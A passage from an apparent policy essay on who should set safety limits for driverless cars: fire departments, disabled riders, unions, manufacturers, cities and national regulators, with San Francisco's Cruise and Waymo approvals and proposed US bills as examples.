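Fire departments have a clear claim to help set limits for driverless cars, because cars that block fire engines directly affect their work. San Francisco's fire department had no such power in August 2023, when California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services there at all hours, despite objections from the department and the city. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street, another state agency suspended Cruise's permits.

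A veto for the fire department would have kept out Cruise's cars, but also Waymo's, which have since had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A veto leaves existing risks in place, and human drivers were already killing people in San Francisco. The power to set one limit, such as the longest acceptable delay to a fire engine, would have protected the department's work without letting it block the whole service.

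James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When more people must agree to a decision, fewer people suffer from choices they never accepted, but agreement is harder to reach. If everyone must agree, the last person to do so can demand a great deal in return. For example, a taxi union with a veto over pedestrian safety limits could use it to bargain about wages.

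Members of the same group can also disagree. At a hearing on driverless cars in Washington, DC, in July 2026, some disabled witnesses supported the cars because ride-hailing drivers often turn away passengers with guide dogs. Others feared that the new services would be just as inaccessible unless the law required otherwise. If disabled people had a single vote, somebody would have to choose which of these witnesses to listen to. Pedestrians are even harder to represent, because most people are pedestrians and few belong to an organisation that speaks for them.

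The Teamsters union sued California over its new rules for driverless trucks, alleging that officials had not properly studied the economic and human harm. Under Koopman and Widen's broad definition of loss, unemployment could count as a safety matter. The proposed law in Washington treats job losses separately from safety. It would tax driverless cars by the mile and divide the money between support for workers and public transport. That seems better than addressing job losses through a safety limit, because a driver who loses work needs income, and making the cars brake earlier won't provide it. The companies generally supported the bill but warned that the tax and the bill's cap on vehicle numbers could hold back their services.

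### When makers set their own targets

Makers have good reasons to want to help set their own limits. They know their systems best, and designs differ so much that a fixed test could suit a car with lidar but make no sense for one without it. A limit written today may also be obsolete in two years. Regulators often lack the staff and data to write a better one, and the European and UN rules allow for this by letting makers define their criteria or methods. Two bills in the US Congress, one for cars and one for trucks, would also rely on safety cases led by the makers.

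Letting a company set its own limits is risky because it gains from choosing limits it can meet, as Boeing gained from its assumption about pilots. Waymo fixes its targets in advance but doesn't publish them. Under the UN guidance, a company would have to explain its method to the authority. Pedestrians would benefit more if the authority then published the limits.

The IDx-DR trial shows that a company can be closely involved in a test without deciding the result. IDx paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. But the limits were fixed beforehand, and the reading centre judged which participants were ill. A driverless car company could likewise propose its limits and run most of the tests itself, provided the regulator approved the limits before seeing any results and somebody else counted the failures. Makers would lose some time and secrecy, but they could still design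 their cars as they liked.

### National rules and city streets

Makers also want one set of rules for the whole country. A car that had to behave differently in every town would be harder to test, and the differences could cause mistakes. NHTSA wants its competency work to lead to a single national standard in place of what it calls a patchwork. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars.

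Cities reply that they find the problems first. People in San Francisco were complaining about blocked fire engines three years before NHTSA wrote to developers about them. Washington councilmember Charles Allen sees an advantage in being a "second mover" that can learn from other places. Cities also know things a national regulator can't easily see, such as which narrow street an ambulance has to use. But cities can be wrong too, and a city's ban may do more to protect taxi revenue than to protect people.

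If a national rule is a minimum, cities can require more, and people there are at least as well protected as before. A maximum prevents cities from doing better, even if the national rule is weak. The truck bill leans towards a maximum because it would let a federal agency override state laws stricter than its own rules. Overriding local bans before the competency standards exist would be riskier still, because road users would lose one protection before gaining another.

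In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. A driverless car doesn't fit this division because the vehicle is also the driver. The EU handles this by approving the vehicle centrally and leaving member states free to regulate how it operates in traffic and local transport. Mullin's bill would divide the work in a similar way. NHTSA would set the standards for how driverless cars must behave around emergency crews, and a local fire chief could ask for a street to be closed to driverless cars during a fire there.
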